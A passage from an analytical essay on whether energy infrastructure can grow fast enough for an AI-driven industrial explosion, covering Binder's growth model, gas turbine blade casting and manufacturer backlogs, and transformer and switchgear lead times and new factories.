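These doubling times assume the economy keeps today's mix of fuels, which Binder doubts it could do for long. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. He therefore recalculates g for an economy that runs entirely on electricity, with factories operating around the clock.

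| Energy supply | g | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's mix | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas extraction needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

At today's costs the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

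Very fast economic growth makes solar less attractive relative to gas because more of solar's cost comes upfront. The owner of a gas plant pays for fuel as the plant burns it, while the owner of a solar farm pays almost the whole cost of 25 years of electricity before selling any. Paying early adds little to the cost when interest rates are low. But in an economy that doubles every year, the steel and machinery used for the solar farm could instead have gone into factories that would have multiplied many times over before the panels wore out.

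In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. For electricity generation, this takes about a month with today's mix and 1.6 years with solar panels. Since no industry can grow faster than its equipment can reproduce itself, solar generation could not grow faster than 0.64 a year even if nothing else held it back.

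Binder gives no transition time for an all-solar economy, but the toy formula allows a rough estimate. With v at 3 and 13% of GDP invested, the first doubling comes after 5.4 years if g is 0.45, compared with 3.7 years if g is 0.79. Four hours of batteries would not carry a steady load through the night, so a grid that had to do that on solar power alone would need more batteries and would grow even more slowly.

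### From 2% a year to 19%

Epoch AI's aggressive scenario of 100 GW for American AI in 2030 would raise the country's peak demand by 2 to 3% a year. Doubling energy output in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling it in 2.4 years would require 33%. If peak supply also doubled in four years, from 745 GW, the US would add an average of 186 GW a year. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make about 54 GW of gas turbines a year by 2028 for the whole world.

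Binder's four years begin when robots can do all the work, but production might speed up earlier. In *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect robots to then take over the physical work, with the number of robots doubling roughly every year. They think this will begin after AI has automated its own research, because research tasks are less varied than physical ones, there is more data on how people do them, and they don't require acting in the physical world. They also expect industry to speed up more slowly than AI did, because robots improve more slowly than chips and algorithms. The computing power that AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency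 of algorithms doubles in a year or less.

The yearly doubling agrees with Binder's later phase, in which the number of robots also doubles about once a year. The tenfold gain before full automation is harder to reconcile with his results. Tenfold growth is more than three doublings, and the energy sector in his results needs 4.9 years for three doublings, even with robots running industry around the clock and no construction delays. A tenfold gain under human labor would therefore take years, unless most of it came from using existing machines and energy better.

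### Testing the assumptions

Binder assumes full automation from the first day, with cheap robots that work well. He acknowledges that the first investors may hesitate and that early robot crews will build more slowly, which would lengthen the transition. He also expects some of the shift toward machinery and automation to happen before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The economists Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if automation stays incomplete. They model production as a chain of tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest tasks limit total output. In their baseline, growth eventually explodes, but AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

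Binder replies to such arguments that people would move to whatever work remained. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But the freed workers would have to be able to do the remaining tasks. In power construction, some of these, such as high-voltage electrical work, could take years to learn, and the first doubling might be over before enough people had trained. Moving workers also wouldn't shorten delays unrelated to labor, such as New Mexico's refusal to let a gas pipeline cross state land.

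Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, because Binder estimates what an economy could do if a planner wanted growth above almost everything else.

For power equipment, the 71 broad sectors are a bigger problem than the missing probabilities. The American tables at that level group gas turbines with farm machinery and air conditioners, and transformers with household appliances. In the model, the planner can therefore make turbines in an air-conditioner factory without retooling it, and machinery output doubles in months. Real turbine makers depend on a few foundries that can cast the blades. Binder acknowledged a similar gap for computer chips when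 he replied to a reader as djbinder. He doubted that chip production would hold growth back, but said he hadn't investigated in detail and that there might be a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delays but leaves out the waiting lists for turbines and transformers. According to the paper, a large transformer takes about three months to make, so a wait of several years reflects the queue and not the production time. This is right in the long run, because a factory with enough capacity has no queue. A determined planner could also pay for many times the capacity of the three largest turbine makers, which expect about $20 billion a year in turbine sales, less than 0.1% of American GDP. But during the first doubling, the queue reflects a shortage of capacity, and robots would have to add capacity much faster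 than manufacturers do now for power to double in four years.

Binder's construction delays are also short by today's standards. He argues that the effective delay is about half the construction time because builders spend the money gradually, so a combined-cycle gas plant that takes two to three years to build has a delay of 1 to 1.5 years. If everything had that delay and the economy invested half its GDP, the first doubling would take about six to seven years, extrapolating from the table. Transmission lines now take longer, though much of that time goes to permits and negotiation. Binder's faster scenario in the third part removes regulatory time entirely, which assumes that governments would agree to it.

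Binder's use of American data is a less serious limitation than his treatment of trade. He repeats the free-labor calculation for 18 industrial countries, with coarser tables. Apart from Ireland and Britain, whose data he considers unreliable, the results range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. The US result is 0.54, equal to the average. The comparison leaves out China and other developing economies. The American tables include imported goods in what industries buy, but Binder requires domestic factories to supply all additional production. Some of those factories would have to make things that few American companies make now. Because the tables group products into broad sectors, they don't show how little of that capacity exists.

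Binder's estimates are too slow because they assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, when companies chose them to save labor. With robots doing the work, companies could drop offices and driver's cabs, run every plant closer to the standard of the best, and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder estimates that such changes would raise g to between 1 and 2 a year. Several inputs are guesses, including figures from the AI model Claude for how much capital each type of equipment could save.

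His fourth part describes solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, such a system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days, and energy supply could double in about two weeks. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The first doubling would take longer because it starts from today's factories. With g between 1 and 2 and 13% of GDP invested, the toy formula gives one to three years, depending on v.

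## Can gas turbine makers raise output fast enough?

Unlike the factories in Binder's model, real factories can't switch from making air conditioners to making gas turbines, mainly because of the parts closest to the flame. Heavy-duty gas turbines are large stationary machines for power plants, and each can produce several hundred megawatts. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of them. All three are expanding, but customers have been ordering far more turbines than they can make.

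### Why the hot section is hard to make

A gas turbine's compressor squeezes air to about 20 times atmospheric pressure, and its combustors burn natural gas in that air. The hot gas turns the shaft as it expands through several rows of blades, with stationary vanes between the rows to steer it. The compressor uses more than half of the power the blades produce, and the generator gets the rest. Hotter gas yields more useful power from the same airflow, so designers have raised the temperature for decades. In the newest machines the gas enters the blades at about 1,600°C, although the blades' nickel alloys melt at around 1,350°C.

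The blades survive because air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and out through small holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. A thin ceramic coating slows the heat further. The blades also have to withstand the force of their own rotation. A 10 kg blade 1.2 meters from the axis, turning 3,600 times a minute, pulls outward with a force equal to the weight of about 170 tonnes. Under that load, the hot metal slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. Cracks tend to start at the boundaries between crystals in the metal, especially those that run across the direction of the pull.

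Ordinary casting produces many small crystals with boundaries in every direction. In directional solidification, the foundry chills the bottom of the mold and lowers it slowly out of the furnace, so the crystals grow lengthwise and few boundaries run across the blade. For a single-crystal blade, the mold has a narrow spiral passage at the bottom that lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows to fill the blade. The hottest rows of advanced turbines use directionally solidified or single-crystal blades.

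Each hollow blade starts as a brittle ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. Workers mold wax around the core, coat the wax in layers of ceramic, melt the wax out and pour in molten alloy under vacuum. They then dissolve the core with a caustic solution, X-ray the casting, machine the root that holds it to the rotor, drill the cooling holes and apply the coatings. If the core shifts by a fraction of a millimeter, one wall comes out too thin. A stray crystal can also ruin the casting. Power-plant blades are harder to cast than jet-engine blades because they are larger and cool more slowly, which gives defects more time to form.

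Only a few foundries can cast these blades at scale. The two largest, Precision Castparts and Howmet, are both American and also cast blades for jet engines, whose makers have long order books too. Owners of existing turbines compete for the same castings, because the hottest blades last only a few years of continuous running. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects production of new equipment to take priority over upgrades at times, according to an automated news report from MarketBeat. New turbines will also add to demand for spare parts later.

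There is little public evidence for Elon Musk's claim that casting is the limit on turbine output. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power blamed the capacity of the whole supply chain in an interview for S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Mitsubishi expects about 30% more output from reorganizing its Takasago plant in western Japan, with little new investment, according to a Russian account, ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернизирует производство газовых турбин*. Managers there reviewed more than 1,000 processes, gave different turbine models separate assembly lines and cut the number of times workers have to reset machines. If the plan works, castings weren't the main limit on Takasago's output, at least for the first 30% increase.

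### The order books

Customers ordered more than 100 GW of gas turbines worldwide in 2025, according to S&P Global data reported in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow 2026). Only the peak of the early-2000s boom was higher. Demand averaged 30 GW a year in the decade before COVID-19, according to Cavada.

Turbine makers count both firm orders, which are contracts to buy a turbine, and slot reservations. A slot reservation is a paid claim on a future place in the factory's schedule, which the buyer can later turn into an order. Siemens Energy's reservations become orders within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

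| Maker | Firm orders, June 2026 | Including reservations | Recent output | Planned output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW in June; at least 130 GW expected by the end of 2026 | 20 GW a year, the target rate for the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW expected by the end of September 2026 | 15–16 GW in fiscal 2026 | Over 30 GW by 2028, according to Epoch AI |
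| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | No figure | No figure | Twice the 2024 level |

Most of GE Vernova's numbers come from *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). The forecast of 130 GW comes from a late October report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Siemens Energy's firm orders and output come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Jaffe gives both 35 GW and 32 GW for Mitsubishi, and the higher number matches *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026).

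GE Vernova's gas turbine orders, including reservations, totaled only 62 GW in September 2025 (GE Vernova 2025). It signed 52 GW of new contracts in the first nine months of 2026, but in the second quarter it shipped 3 GW, a pace of 12 GW a year. If it has reached 20 GW a year, it can only have done so recently.

### When GE Vernova's queue clears

Suppose GE Vernova ends 2026 with 130 GW under contract and takes no more orders. Its output targets are 24 GW for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030. The figures below for other years are based on the assumption that output rises steadily between the targets and then stays at 30 GW.

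| Year | Output | Still to deliver at year end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 108 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 84 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 57 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 27 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 0 |

With the expansion, the queue would clear in late 2031. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, it would clear in mid-2033, about a year and a half later. If half of the reservations were canceled, the queue would clear around autumn 2030, assuming June's split between reservations and firm orders. June's 53 GW of firm orders alone would keep the factories busy only until late 2028.

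GE Vernova is still taking orders, however. Strazik expects it to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, at least 90 GW of it firm, and said this would in effect sell the company out through 2032. That is consistent with its planned output of 141 GW from 2028 to 2032. To reach 150 GW, the company would have to sign about 42 GW of contracts in 2027, nearly twice what it would make that year, so its queue would still be growing.

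A new customer doesn't necessarily go to the back of the queue, because some buyers reserve dates well before they need a machine. In late 2026, GE Vernova was still selling slots for 2030 and 2031, along with several for 2032.

The outlook for Siemens Energy depends even more on its expansion. If it held 95 GW of commitments in September 2026 and kept making 16 GW a year, delivering them would take six years. If output rose to 22 GW in fiscal 2027 and 30 GW a year from 2028, it would clear the backlog in early 2030. Jaffe reported a wait of about three years. A few months earlier, Siemens Energy sales executive Jessica Jensen had told a conference that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Womack 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). Cavada said Mitsubishi was signing new contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034.

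### How much of the queue is for data centers

Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year in the coming years. It puts the base market at 70 to 80 GW, mostly from countries replacing coal with gas. The remaining 30 to 50 GW, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the total, would come mostly from data centers.

The share is higher in the United States. American customers ordered 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines in 2025, about half of the world's orders, after averaging less than 10 GW a year over the previous two decades. Jensen, who sells large power equipment there, said that data-center developers placed most of Siemens Energy's new turbine orders. Data-center operators are about 20% of GE Vernova's some 100 buyers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, which relays a report by Datacenter Dynamics, but their share of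 the gigawatts could be very different.

All of these counts leave out turbines that utilities buy to supply data centers. Eisaku Ito, Mitsubishi's chief executive, expects the cost of off-grid power to push data centers back to utilities (Penrod 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). If he is right, data centers' share of direct turbine orders could fall while AI's use of gas power keeps growing.

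One of the largest single orders is from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and major backer of OpenAI, for just under 8 GW of GE Vernova equipment at one site in Ohio. The order equals a third of GE Vernova's planned output for 2028. GE Vernova has already collected more than half of the contract's value, far above the usual prepayment for on-site power. Large shipments don't start until 2028 and 2029. Strazik called the project on track and declined to discuss SoftBank's finances. If SoftBank couldn't pay the rest, GE Vernova would have to find another buyer, which looks easy while the queue is this long. A cancellation would be more serious in a wider AI downturn, when other data-center buyers would probably cancel too.

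Data centers also get turbines by delaying other customers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that so much capacity had gone to data centers and the United States that buyers who wanted turbines for other uses had postponed decisions. These buyers could return once the wait shortens, which would keep factories busy for longer but slow any further drop in the queue.

### Why makers expand cautiously

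In the late 1990s, several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants. By 2002 the country was adding nearly 60 GW of gas capacity a year, more than demand required. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001, lenders cut financing and developers canceled orders. American turbine orders fell by about four fifths and stayed low for two decades.

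General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, bought the French company Alstom's power business in 2015, shortly before demand for large turbines fell again. It announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division in 2017, and the next year it wrote off about $22 billion, largely because of that purchase. Past boom-and-bust cycles have made all three makers wary of investments that might not pay off, according to S&P Global analysts cited in Energi Media's *More gas turbines for data centres may signal lost opportunity for solar*.

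That caution may be sensible. Luckow expects the world's additions of gas capacity to peak at 96 GW in 2030, then settle at about 60 GW a year until mid-century, which would leave an industry built to supply 96 GW running at less than two thirds of capacity. Siemens Energy estimates a larger base market of 70 to 80 GW, even without data centers. Spare parts reduce the risk of idle capacity a little, since a line that makes blades for new turbines can also make replacements, and Strazik expects the newest turbines to need more overhauls in the 2030s.

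Lack of money isn't holding the makers back. GE Vernova had $13.1 billion in cash in June 2026 and had already returned more to shareholders that year than in all of 2025. Siemens Energy plans to buy back another €9 billion of its shares by 2030, according to a Turkish account of its annual results, *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. Mitsubishi initially committed about $320 million to expanding turbine production. It has since announced a $490 million expansion of its plant in Savannah, Georgia (Pattanaik, 2026, *Mitsubishi Power reveals $490m expansion of Savannah facility*). These sums are small beside the makers' order books. Siemens Energy's reached €164 billion across its whole business, including grid equipment and servicing.

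Turbine makers also profit from the shortage. Strazik said that GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost 10 to 20% more than at the end of 2025, on a comparable basis. ServerNews reported that the average price per kilowatt in 2026 is expected to be nearly 50% above the 2025 average. Both can be right, because prices had already risen during 2025 and the second comparison probably includes changes in what customers bought. Costs account for some of the rise. Energi Media, citing Bloomberg, reported that the cost of making a turbine had nearly doubled in recent years because of materials, supplies and staffing. But GE Vernova's margins also widened, which its finance chief credited partly to favorable prices and selective order-taking. A maker that doubled its output would sell more turbines but could lose some of that margin.

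Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August 2026 that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders. Bank analyst Moses Sutton expected GE Vernova's move to 30 GW to depend on how many future orders became firm.

### From ordering a new line to full output

GE Vernova is adding machines to its existing plants, which is faster than acquiring land, getting permits and constructing new buildings. By mid-2026 it had installed about 325 new machines and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Strazik said around 80% of the equipment needed for 30 GW a year would be in place by the end of 2027. A new machine typically takes 6 to 12 months to reach its planned output while workers learn to run it and correct faults.

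On that schedule, most of the machines would be working at full speed by the end of 2028, but the company doesn't expect to reach 30 GW until 2030. The final fifth of the equipment would explain some of the delay. Suppliers of castings and other large parts, or assembly and testing, probably explain some of the rest, because they have to grow at the same pace as machining.

To add a casting line, a foundry has to order and install vacuum furnaces, make trial blades, and cut some of them open to check the walls and crystals. The turbine maker must approve the process for each blade design before using the parts. Yields often start low and improve as workers adjust the temperatures and the speed at which the mold leaves the furnace. If equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, installation 6 months, approval 6 to 12 months, and reaching normal yields another 6 to 12, a new line takes two and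 a half to four years. These are rough assumptions, but they are in line with the two to three years that Knuhtsen and colleagues gave for new power-equipment production.

Some of the approval time is hard to cut. Mitsubishi Power certifies new manufacturing methods and tests its turbines in a grid-connected plant for at least 8,000 hours, or 11 months of continuous running. A second foundry making an existing blade might not need the full test, but a new alloy or design would. A crack that appears only after thousands of hours could shut down every turbine with the same part, so buyers and insurers have good reason to want the long test.

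A casting line ordered at the start of 2027 would therefore add almost no power for data centers before 2030, because manufacturers would still have to put its blades into turbines and crews would have to install the turbines.

### New entrants, refurbished turbines and Chinese makers

Developing a large turbine takes about a decade. Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company, started work on one in 2013, and it entered commercial operation in 2023. In 2025 the company sold two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company. Ten a year would add just under 4 GW, about 3% of the yearly demand that Siemens Energy expects. A new company starting today would probably not have a turbine ready this decade, and it would need castings from the same few foundries that existing manufacturers use unless it built its own foundry.

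Refurbished turbines can arrive sooner than new ones, but the supply of used machines is limited. Owners can move a turbine from a retired plant or upgrade one that is already running. Better blades and more airflow can raise output by several percent. An upgrade takes few extra castings if the plant is due for an overhaul, because it needs new blades anyway. Otherwise, the same blades would add far more power in a new turbine. Companies also convert old aircraft engines into generators, and Mitsubishi's orders for these have risen, but the machines are much smaller.

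Chinese companies have built large turbines for years in partnership with foreign makers, often with imported hot-section parts. Their own designs are at an earlier stage. Dongfang Electric sells a 50 MW turbine, and a state-backed program first fired a 300 MW model in 2024. China also needs many turbines at home. Luckow expects the country's gas fleet to grow from about 164 GW in 2025 to 270 GW in 2035, or nearly 11 GW a year. All of that growth would come from large combined-cycle plants, which a 50 MW turbine doesn't suit.

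Chinese makers could help American data centers indirectly by winning customers elsewhere. Luckow expects the Middle East's gas capacity to grow by 145 GW between 2025 and 2035. If Chinese companies supplied a third of that, they would free nearly 5 GW a year of other makers' output. But power companies usually want a long operating record before they buy a large turbine, so most of the extra supply would come in the 2030s.

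### What would show that output can double in two years

The best precedent is the last boom, when American additions of gas capacity more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. But makers could meet that demand partly by sending the United States turbines that might otherwise have gone abroad, and those turbines ran cooler than today's. The boom shows that factories and builders can move quickly when buyers pay, although it is weaker evidence of how fast the world could double its output of the most advanced blades.

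Gas turbine makers' current plans fall well short of doubling world output. GE Vernova's targets imply a 20% increase between 2026 and 2028. Luckow estimates that all makers' plans together could raise capacity by roughly 30% by 2030. GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's targets alone would add about 25 GW, so he is probably either discounting them or counting from a base that includes many smaller manufacturers. If one company doubled its production, world output would rise by 15 to 40%, according to an estimate Utility Dive reported in 2025.

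Shipments are the most direct evidence of rising output, because companies sign contracts and announce factories years before they deliver the turbines. To double from 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would have to ship 10 GW a quarter, more than three times what it shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Siemens Energy would have to roughly double its fiscal 2026 output by 2028 to meet its target. It has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans another 15, but turbines of that size would supply only a few gigawatts a year, so most of the increase would have to come from its large turbines.

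Turbine makers could also raise shipments by using blades needed for repairs, so it matters whether owners of existing turbines get replacements on time. Foundries would have to order furnaces well before turbine output doubled, and their delivery times for new blades would have to hold steady or fall as orders grew. A lower premium for early delivery would be another good sign, unless orders had also fallen.

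Mitsubishi will provide the earliest test. In August 2025 Ito set out to double capacity within two years, according to The Japan Times (2025), after concluding that a planned 30% increase wasn't enough. A year later Nishio still described doubling from the 2024 level as a future goal and said the expansion was "progressing smoothly". If Mitsubishi ships turbines at twice its 2024 rate by late 2027, the doubling will have taken about three years, and a good part of the gain will have come from better use of an existing plant.

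## Transformers and switchgear: the shortage, and data-center designs that need less of them

Each new power plant on the grid needs a generator step-up transformer, and the data center it supplies needs more transformers and switchgear. Buyers typically wait two to three years for a large transformer, which is usually less than the wait for a new heavy-duty gas turbine. But a data center that draws on existing power plants has no turbine to wait for, so late transformers or switchgear can delay its opening.

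### Making a large transformer

A transformer has two copper coils around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil keeps reversing the core's magnetism, which produces a voltage in the other coil. The voltages are proportional to the number of turns, so a transformer with 1,000 turns on the input coil and 100 on the output coil lowers 138 kilovolts (kV) to 13.8 kV.

Manufacturers build transformer cores from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, an iron-silicon alloy whose crystals line up in one direction. The alloy magnetizes easily in that direction and wastes far less power as heat than ordinary steel would. Few mills can roll and heat-treat it correctly. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

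Workers still do much of the winding by hand. The high-voltage coil is usually a tall stack of flat discs wound from one continuous conductor. Virginia Transformer's *Winding* describes how a worker winds a disc from the inside out, then turns it over by hand so the conductor can continue into the next disc. The conductor is copper wire made to exacting specifications, and Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske) lists its limited supply among the reported bottlenecks.

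The coils' paper and pressboard insulation is 8–10% water by weight, according to Virginia Transformer. The water weakens the insulation and shortens the transformer's life. Workers fit the coils onto the core and load the assembly into a vacuum chamber, where hot solvent vapor heats the insulation and drives the water out. Large units need days of drying. Better equipment can shorten this step. In its journal ABB Review (2005), the manufacturer ABB described a system that it claimed was faster and used as little as half the energy.

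In Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024), workers then lower the assembly into its tank and send it for final testing. Test engineers simulate lightning strikes and run the unit above its normal voltage. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart and rewind a coil. According to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for coil manufacturers, makers can't mass-produce large transformers because each one has to fit a particular project and pass its own tests.

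A factory can't work faster than its slowest station. If each transformer occupies the test bay for a week, one bay can test at most 52 a year, however many winders the company hires. Most of a buyer's wait, though, is time in the queue. Suppose a transformer has a lead time of 143 weeks, with 20 for engineering and approval, 13 for manufacturing and 110 in the queue. If the factory doubled its output and orders stayed the same, the queue would shrink to 55 weeks and the lead time to 88.

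### Lead times in 2026

As recently as 2020, a transformer took months to arrive. Average lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). (NIAC is a council that advises the US president on infrastructure.)

The mid-2025 averages below come from Boucher and colleagues and, for pad-mounts, from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). A pad-mount is a box-shaped transformer that sits on a concrete slab outside a building and supplies it with low-voltage power. For 2026, pv magazine reports an estimate by the consultancy PwC for high-capacity units, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) covers power transformers as a whole. Foley & Lardner cites the other 2026 ranges, which come from one contractor's own purchases. The price increases are from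 Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

| Equipment | Average US wait, mid-2025 | Waits reported in 2026 | Price increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks | Up to 4 years for high-capacity units | 45% since 2019 |
| Other power transformers | 128 weeks | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | 77% since 2019 |
| Three-phase pad-mounts | 46 weeks | 40–65 weeks | Up to 95% since 2019 for some small transformers |
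| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 52–80 weeks for medium voltage | 50% since 2021 for medium voltage |

Wood Mackenzie's lead times look much longer than Rystad's partly because Rystad gives only lower limits. Wood Mackenzie's 143 weeks (33 months) for step-up transformers is consistent with Rystad's "over 24 months" for the largest units. The difference is harder to explain for ordinary power transformers, which averaged 29 months in Wood Mackenzie's survey. It may arise because Rystad wrote nearly a year later, covers markets outside the United States, and possibly includes more small units.

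Quoted lead times also depend on when the count starts. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months and that "there is not a shortage". He counts from when the engineering drawings are approved, which is after the order, and he earns 12–15% on each sale. Tarver blames utilities for buying only from approved vendors. He may be partly right, since a buyer who accepts an unfamiliar manufacturer can join a shorter queue, but a transformer that fails in service can shut down a site until a replacement arrives. Data-center developers can more easily take that risk with equipment they own than with a substation that the utility will run.

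A developer ordering in late 2026 could reasonably plan on 12 to 18 months for a smaller power transformer from a maker with room in its schedule, and two to three years for a large one from an established maker. The highest voltages have the longest waits, including PwC's four years and the more than three years reported in Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026).

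Lead times for switchgear and pad-mounts are shorter but have been growing. Wood Mackenzie's average for three-phase pad-mounts rose from 30 weeks to 46 in one quarter of 2025. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the firm put lead times for data-center electrical equipment at 18 to 36 months. That range is longer than the contractor's for switchgear and pad-mounts, probably because it also includes large transformers.

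Higher prices have not yet eliminated the queues. Some of the price increase went to steel and copper, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled. pv magazine reports that some developers refurbish old units while they wait.

### New factories

Manufacturers invested $7 billion in new plants in 2023 and 2024, about half of it to serve the American market, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*. Most of the 50 or more projects are due between 2025 and 2027. Power Magazine and Foley & Lardner describe the North American projects.

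| Plant | Product | Due | Capacity added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | Transformers | 2026 | 30% more American output |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | Early 2027 | 57 units a year at full capacity |
| Eaton, Jonesville, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | 2027 | No figure |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | 2028 | Largest such plant in the country |
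| Hitachi Energy, Varennes, Quebec | Large power transformers | No date | Nearly triple the plant's output |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | Transformers | No date | 70% more output |

A single factory can make a large difference. If the Charlotte plant made only step-up transformers for 400 MW turbines, its 57 units a year would serve 23 GW of new plants, almost as much turbine capacity as GE Vernova plans to build in 2028. But it will make other kinds too, and it will need time to train winders before it reaches 57 a year.

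Rystad expects new factories and expansions to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of yearly transformer production capacity worldwide in 2026. A GVA, the unit of transformer size, is close to a gigawatt. Electricity usually passes through about four transformers between a power plant and a data center's servers, so 200 GVA could supply at most 50 GW of new demand a year. Much of the output will replace old units. More than half of the small transformers on American distribution networks are past their expected lifetimes, though utilities can keep many of them running longer.

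Forecasts for 2030 conflict. Boucher and colleagues expect the American shortage of step-up transformers to fall from over 700 units in 2025 to 140, partly because of new factories and partly because weaker government support for renewables will reduce demand from solar and wind projects, which also need these transformers. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounts to get worse as data centers and factories buy more. *Solving the Gridlock*, from the energy research institute RMI, concludes that the announced plants won't close the gaps by 2030 and that past booms and busts have made manufacturers cautious, as has happened with turbine makers.

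Yao and Dvorkin (2026), two engineers at Johns Hopkins University, are more pessimistic in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They converted forecasts of demand for transformers and power electronics into tonnes of metal and compared these with the metal likely to reach manufacturers. If demand grows fast, the United States would lack about 270 GVA of equipment in 2030, or 28.5% of what it needs. Copper would run short first, in 2027. Dvorkin told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that he expects utilities to bid against data-center developers who pay extra for speed, and to pass the cost on to households.

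The shortage's 2027 start date is less certain than it looks, because it coincides with a projected doubling of demand, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, even in the study's slower scenario. The copper limit is also doubtful. At the study's 66 tonnes per GVA, the projected US supply of 632 GVA of transformers in 2030 would contain about 42,000 tonnes of copper. The United States uses well over a million tonnes a year, so transformer makers could get more by outbidding other buyers. The paper also puts the copper going into all such equipment in 2030 at only 9,200 tonnes, which is hard to reconcile with its 632 GVA figure.

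Yao and Dvorkin find no shortage of grid transformers before 2030, partly because their model allocates metal to transformers first. But Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30% shortfall in American power transformers in 2025. Yao and Dvorkin model metal supply and leave out winders, drying chambers and test bays, so their model can't show a shortage caused by limited factory capacity.

Imports can't be relied on to fill the gap. S&P Global reports that Hitachi Energy's backlog exceeds its capacity and that the company plans to spend $6 billion on its factories worldwide by 2027. Six equipment makers in India have reported supply problems, according to Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*. American tariffs make imports more expensive, and in August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment.

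RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid data centers still need many of the same scarce parts.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Marshall reports that data centers could account for 40% of the American power-equipment market by 2030, compared with less than 2% at the start of the decade. Designing them to need less of this equipment could therefore ease the shortage for other buyers too.

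In today's usual layout, pad-mounts lower the substation's 13.8 kV to 480 volts of alternating current (AC), which then goes through three more stages:

1. A backup system turns it into direct current (DC), which batteries can store, and then back into AC.
2. Power supplies in the rack turn it into DC again, at about 50 volts.
3. Converters on the circuit boards lower it in steps to about one volt for the chips.

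Each conversion step loses some power as heat. An 800-volt DC design converts AC to DC once, before the power reaches the racks. Batteries connect to the DC line, so the backup system doesn't have to convert the power back to AC. The racks need only DC converters, which lower the 800 volts to what the boards use.

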